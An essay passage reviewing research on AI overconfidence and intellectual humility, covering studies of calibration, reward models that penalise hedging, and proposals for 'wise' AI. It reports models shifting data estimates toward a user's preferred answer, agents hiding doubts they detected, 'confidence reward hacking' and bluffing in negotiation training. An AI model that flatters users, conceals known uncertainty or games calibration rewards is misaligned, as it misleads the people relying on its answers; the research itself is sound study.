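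Allen and Peterson (2026) used this advantage in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. They gave 14 models invented price data from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. The data contained price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments and none in three others. One prompt asked neutrally for the effect of the mergers. A second began by saying that the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and a third began by saying that the user wanted to show that they had not. They ran each prompt 30 times on most models. Since the data stayed the same, the user's wishes should not have changed the estimates.

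The models with the most accurate estimates under the neutral prompt often lowered them most when the user wanted to find no effect. Allen and Peterson suggest that a skilled analyst sees more defensible ways to analyse the same data, and so has more ways to reach the answer someone wants. A skilled reader also picks up hints about what that answer is. They acknowledge that the opposite result was equally plausible beforehand, because an analyst who can separate signal from noise might also recognise that a user's wishes are irrelevant.

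The study's measure may exaggerate the pattern, however, because it divides the drop in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. Suppose that under pressure an accurate model's estimate falls from 4% to 1%, while a poor model's falls from 20% to 15%. On this measure, the accurate model's drop is 75% and the poor model's only 25%, although the poor model's estimate fell further in percentage points. A second score, which gave points for sound methods and correct results, also fell most for the best models, but their scores started higher and so had more room to fall. The study is good evidence that capable models can shift their answers toward what a user wants, but weaker evidence that they do so more than other models.

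In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search over many steps, respond to conflicting evidence. The conflict was either between two sources or between the evidence an agent found and what the model already "believed". A humble agent should notice the conflict, try to resolve it, and tell the user if it remains unresolved. The researchers tested five combinations of model and software. Some of the more accurate ones noticed a conflict while working, then gave a wrong answer without mentioning any doubt.

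That is a machine version of the gap between ability and humility, and scoring the steps separately shows it. But the score for telling the user counts only wrong answers, so an agent that added "I may be mistaken" to everything would get full marks. Instructions to be more open about uncertainty often made agents admit doubt more frequently but also less accurate. This result is hard to interpret because the agents may have learned when to doubt themselves, or they may just have hedged more.

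### Why the correlations don't carry over

The human correlations come from comparing members of one species, with similar brains and broadly similar lives, whereas AI models differ in their size, their training text and what their developers reward. We also can't predict from a correlation across individuals what will happen when one individual changes. People who type fast tend to make fewer errors because they have practised more, yet any one of them will make more errors if she speeds up. Similarly, we can't infer from brighter people's slightly better forecasts what happens to a model's self-knowledge when its developer makes it ten times larger.

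Differences in human IQ also can't be converted into differences between models, because an IQ score ranks someone within a population and models have no natural population. Suppose five models score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 on some test. Their standard deviation is about 7, and the best model is 1.4 standard deviations above average. Adding an old model that scores 20 raises the standard deviation to 23 and puts the best model only 0.9 standard deviations above average, though its score hasn't changed. A correlation of 0.22 with human intelligence therefore doesn't support any definite prediction about the next generation of models.

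A model's abilities are also more uneven than a person's. In Cash and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to people at trivia but could hardly recognise a sketch. In a person, that gap would probably suggest a neurological problem. Models tend to improve at many things at once, so "capability" is a meaningful term, but it is a poor guide to any particular skill. A model's ability to judge its own answers might lag behind its other skills.

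In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident. Most could predict to some extent which tasks they would complete, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The way a company trains its models may therefore affect this ability more than how capable the models are.

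### Whether training could recreate the causes of human overconfidence

People may be overconfident for reasons that don't apply to machines. But a cause that looks peculiarly human can have a counterpart in training.

| Proposed cause in people | Could training recreate it? |
|---|---|
| Confidence brings status | Yes, if the people who rate answers prefer confident ones |
| Overrating oneself helps win contests | Possibly, if models train against rivals |
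| Thinking well of oneself feels good | No obvious counterpart |
| Accepting a first answer saves effort | Possibly, if training rewards short or fast answers |
| People have poor information about how they did | Yes, in any system that judges itself imperfectly |

In several of the six studies in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), overconfident people gained higher status in their groups. A chatbot has no status to gain, but its developers commonly train it on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like confidence, this process could make a chatbot confident even if it has no motive to be.

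Suppose raters take off h points whenever an answer includes a hedge such as "I'm not sure", but forgive d points if a hedged answer turns out to be wrong. A model with a chance p of being right gains by hedging only if

(1 − p) × d > h, which means p < 1 − h / d.

Suppose a hedge lowers the model's score by h = 0.2 points, but raters take off d = 0.5 fewer points for a wrong answer if it was hedged. Hedging then raises the model's expected score when it is less than 60% likely to be right. Raters who don't check the answers can't make this allowance, so for them d is zero and hedging always lowers the score.

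Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found such a penalty. They used one reward model to score different ways of introducing an answer about a country's capital. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings behind that reward model, people also chose hedged answers less often than plain ones, but they did not favour emphatic answers. Training on these ratings is therefore likely to produce a model that does not express its uncertainty.

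Whether a model states an answer plainly or emphatically may make little difference to users. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to obscure questions, and the participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Raters' preferences may also depend on how a model expresses confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested rewarded answers more highly when they had a high confidence score attached. Both studies used models that are now old, and developers may have changed their methods since.

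Models can also pick up human habits from the text they are trained on. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the confidence a model expresses partly reflects how often different expressions appear in that text. If people write confidently because it brings them status, a model could copy their wording without having anything to gain.

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents an evolutionary model in which overconfidence is advantageous when the prize is large compared with what competitors lose by fighting for it. Suppose a prize is worth 10 points, fighting uses up 2, and a woman has a 30% chance of winning. Her expected gain from fighting is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 point. But if she fights only when she thinks she is stronger, she will stay out unless she overrates herself.

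An agent that works out the expected gain doesn't need the false belief, because it will fight even with a 30% chance of winning. It might still gain by bluffing. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations of similar contests in which bluffing tended to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence, and high real ability could go with both. Training models against each other in negotiations might therefore produce models that hold accurate beliefs but make misleading statements.

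*Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) notes that social scientists usually explain overconfidence by its emotional benefits, such as a good self-image or less anxiety about the future. Developers don't reward models for a good self-image, so this explanation gives no reason to expect models to be overconfident.

People keep their first answers partly because thinking is tiring. An AI model could develop a similar habit if its developer rewarded short answers to save on computing costs. But the developer can also pay for a long check whenever the stakes are high, while it is harder to get a tired person to check their answer thoroughly.

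Poor information is the cause most likely to carry over to AI, because the hard-easy effect it produces comes from arithmetic, not psychology. A model whose estimates of its own performance are imperfect should overestimate itself on hard tasks, however capable it is. As models are given harder problems, they could therefore stay overconfident at the limit of their abilities, even while they become well calibrated on problems that used to be hard.

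### How far developers can choose

Changing habits of confidence without changing anything else is impossible in a person, but developers can come closer to it with a model. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". Moderate values of that reward, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduced wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. The developer decides how cautious the model should be by choosing this reward. At −0.25, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 37.5%, and at 0.3 the threshold rises to 65%.

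Choosing badly can create new problems. If training rewarded only a good Brier score, a model could get a perfect one by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of failure "confidence reward hacking" and proves that some schemes avoid it. One adds a fixed reward for being right. With a reward of 1, an honest model that has a chance p of being right can expect to earn

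p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so it does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The paper also tested a range of other schemes, and found that some push models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence.

Researchers can intervene inside a trained model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of models' overconfidence to a small group of components that produce the stated confidence and respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration.

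A model's humility depends heavily on what its developers aim for. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people could probably design an AI far more intelligent than themselves to be humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone. He compares it to a professor who teaches Kant to undergraduates. She can out-argue any of them but still allow that a student may be right on some point, perhaps by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees with her. The example shows that someone can be far more capable than others and still be humble toward them, but not that anyone will build such an AI. A company whose customers prefer confident answers may not want to.

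### The argument from useful beliefs

Another argument for expecting AI to be humble doesn't depend on evidence about people. False beliefs lead to bad decisions, and a highly capable agent makes good decisions, so its beliefs must be mostly accurate, including those about its own chances of success. Any process that makes agents more capable should therefore also make them better calibrated.

Overconfidence leads to bad decisions. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 for failing, so it should accept only tasks it has more than a two in three chance of completing. If it estimates its chance at 80% when the true chance is 50%, it will accept a task with an estimated gain of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points but an actual average loss of 0.5. Barkan and colleagues observed this problem in AI models, whose decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates but poor because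 those estimates were too optimistic. After failures, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others did not.

In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Hua warns that the first AI systems able to transform society might build dangerous technology because they are too sure it is safe, even if they mean no harm. One commenter replies that any AI intelligent enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it. Another adds that overconfident AIs would start plans that fail, which would limit the damage they do. But a third points out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. That is weak evidence, because we mostly hear about the people whose reckless gambles succeeded.

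The argument from useful beliefs is sound within its scope, and it gives us less reason to worry that an AI agent will share human vanity about tasks it repeats often. But current systems show that an AI can become highly capable well before it becomes well calibrated. The model that settled nine open conjectures for Khaitan and colleagues had predicted that it would settle about 54. The argument also doesn't cover several kinds of humility.

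It concerns what an agent believes, not what it says. An agent may need an accurate estimate to plan well and still gain by giving its user a more optimistic one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly distinguishes calibration, or whether a model's internal states match reality, from humility, or whether its statements respect the limits of what it knows. The agents that noticed a conflict but didn't mention it had the information they needed to give a humble answer.

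Many decisions don't require calibration. An agent that must pick one of three plans with success rates of 40%, 30% and 20% will choose correctly even if it believes they are 90%, 80% and 70%. The error matters only when the agent must decide whether to act at all or how much to stake.

Correcting errors also requires feedback. A model can test software it writes by running it, but if it advises a government on whether a new technology is safe, it may get only one trial and learn the result years later or never. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* expresses the hope that well-calibrated AI will warn people before AI development runs out of control, but nobody can test that kind of advice through repeated trials. Hua proposes forecasting as a test of calibration, but worries that a model could become good at forecasting events and remain a poor judge of its own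 work.

Feedback is even scarcer on questions of value, because no outcome will show whether freedom matters more than happiness. An agent could predict every consequence of a policy perfectly and still be far too sure that the policy is right. Intelligence also seems to help people least on these questions.

### Machines built to be wise

The fullest attempt to connect the human research with AI is *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), by a group of psychologists and computer scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio and Igor Grossmann. They argue that AI has become more intelligent without becoming correspondingly wiser. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle, for example because the goals conflict or the situation is unprecedented. Some strategies, such as the rule of thumb "avoid the worst case", tackle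 the problem itself. Others, such as intellectual humility, are metacognitive and help a person decide which strategies of the first kind to trust.

One example is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who notices that her usual methods don't explain a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague because he knows more about the patient's history, considers whether his view fits this patient, and then defers to it. Her skill as a cardiologist wouldn't have helped if she hadn't noticed that she needed him.

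Johnson and colleagues doubt that ordinary training will produce this kind of judgment, because it usually scores a model's answers rather than its reasoning. A model could learn to write what a wise person would write without choosing its strategies wisely. They suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act on it. Another option is to make the model state both its strategy and its answer, and to reward it only if both are right. If neither works, developers may have to change how models are built, for example by adding a separate part that checks the rest.

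A model rewarded for the strategies it states could learn to say it is being humble without being so, much as people can learn to agree with humble statements on a questionnaire. According to the paper itself, the explanations models give often don't match how they reached their answers.

The paper also argues that existing tests of calibration are too narrow, because a quiz with definite answers differs greatly from a family quarrel or a moral dilemma. That is fair, but researchers need definite answers to tell humility from mere hedging. On a dilemma with no agreed answer, human raters would have to judge how wise a response is, and raters have already been shown to dislike doubt.

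Wiser people tend to care more about the common good, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that wise AI might too. This inference from people to machines faces the same objection as the hopeful argument about intelligence, because the link in people may come from upbringing or the need for a good reputation. They partly concede the point in discussing whether AI wisdom would resemble ours. Human metacognition mostly exists to save scarce mental effort, and a machine with far more computing power might develop something quite different.

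In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius who still needs wisdom from its parents. The comparison fits current AI but may mislead about future systems, because children usually become wiser as they grow up, while a larger model isn't necessarily wiser than its predecessor.

More optimistically, a suitable tool might make up for models' poor self-judgement. A commenter on a LessWrong *Summary* of the paper recalls that people used to discuss how bad language models were at mathematics, until developers gave them calculators and the ability to run code. Similarly, a program might record a model's past predictions and correct its confidence. This would help most where past predictions have known outcomes, so it has the same limits as the argument from useful beliefs.

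### What would favour each side

A good test would compare models of different sizes trained the same way, without any reward for stating honest confidence or declining to answer. Each model would get questions hard enough that it answers about 60% correctly, so the larger ones couldn't look better just by knowing more.

The hopeful view would gain support if the larger models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the smaller models' did, and if the larger models volunteered doubts mainly when they were wrong. The result would be more convincing if it also held for subjects on which training gives no feedback.

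The evidence would favour the pessimistic view if larger models could solve much harder problems but were no better at identifying which of their answers were likely to be wrong, and if a user's wishes shifted their estimates by as many percentage points as they shifted those of smaller models.
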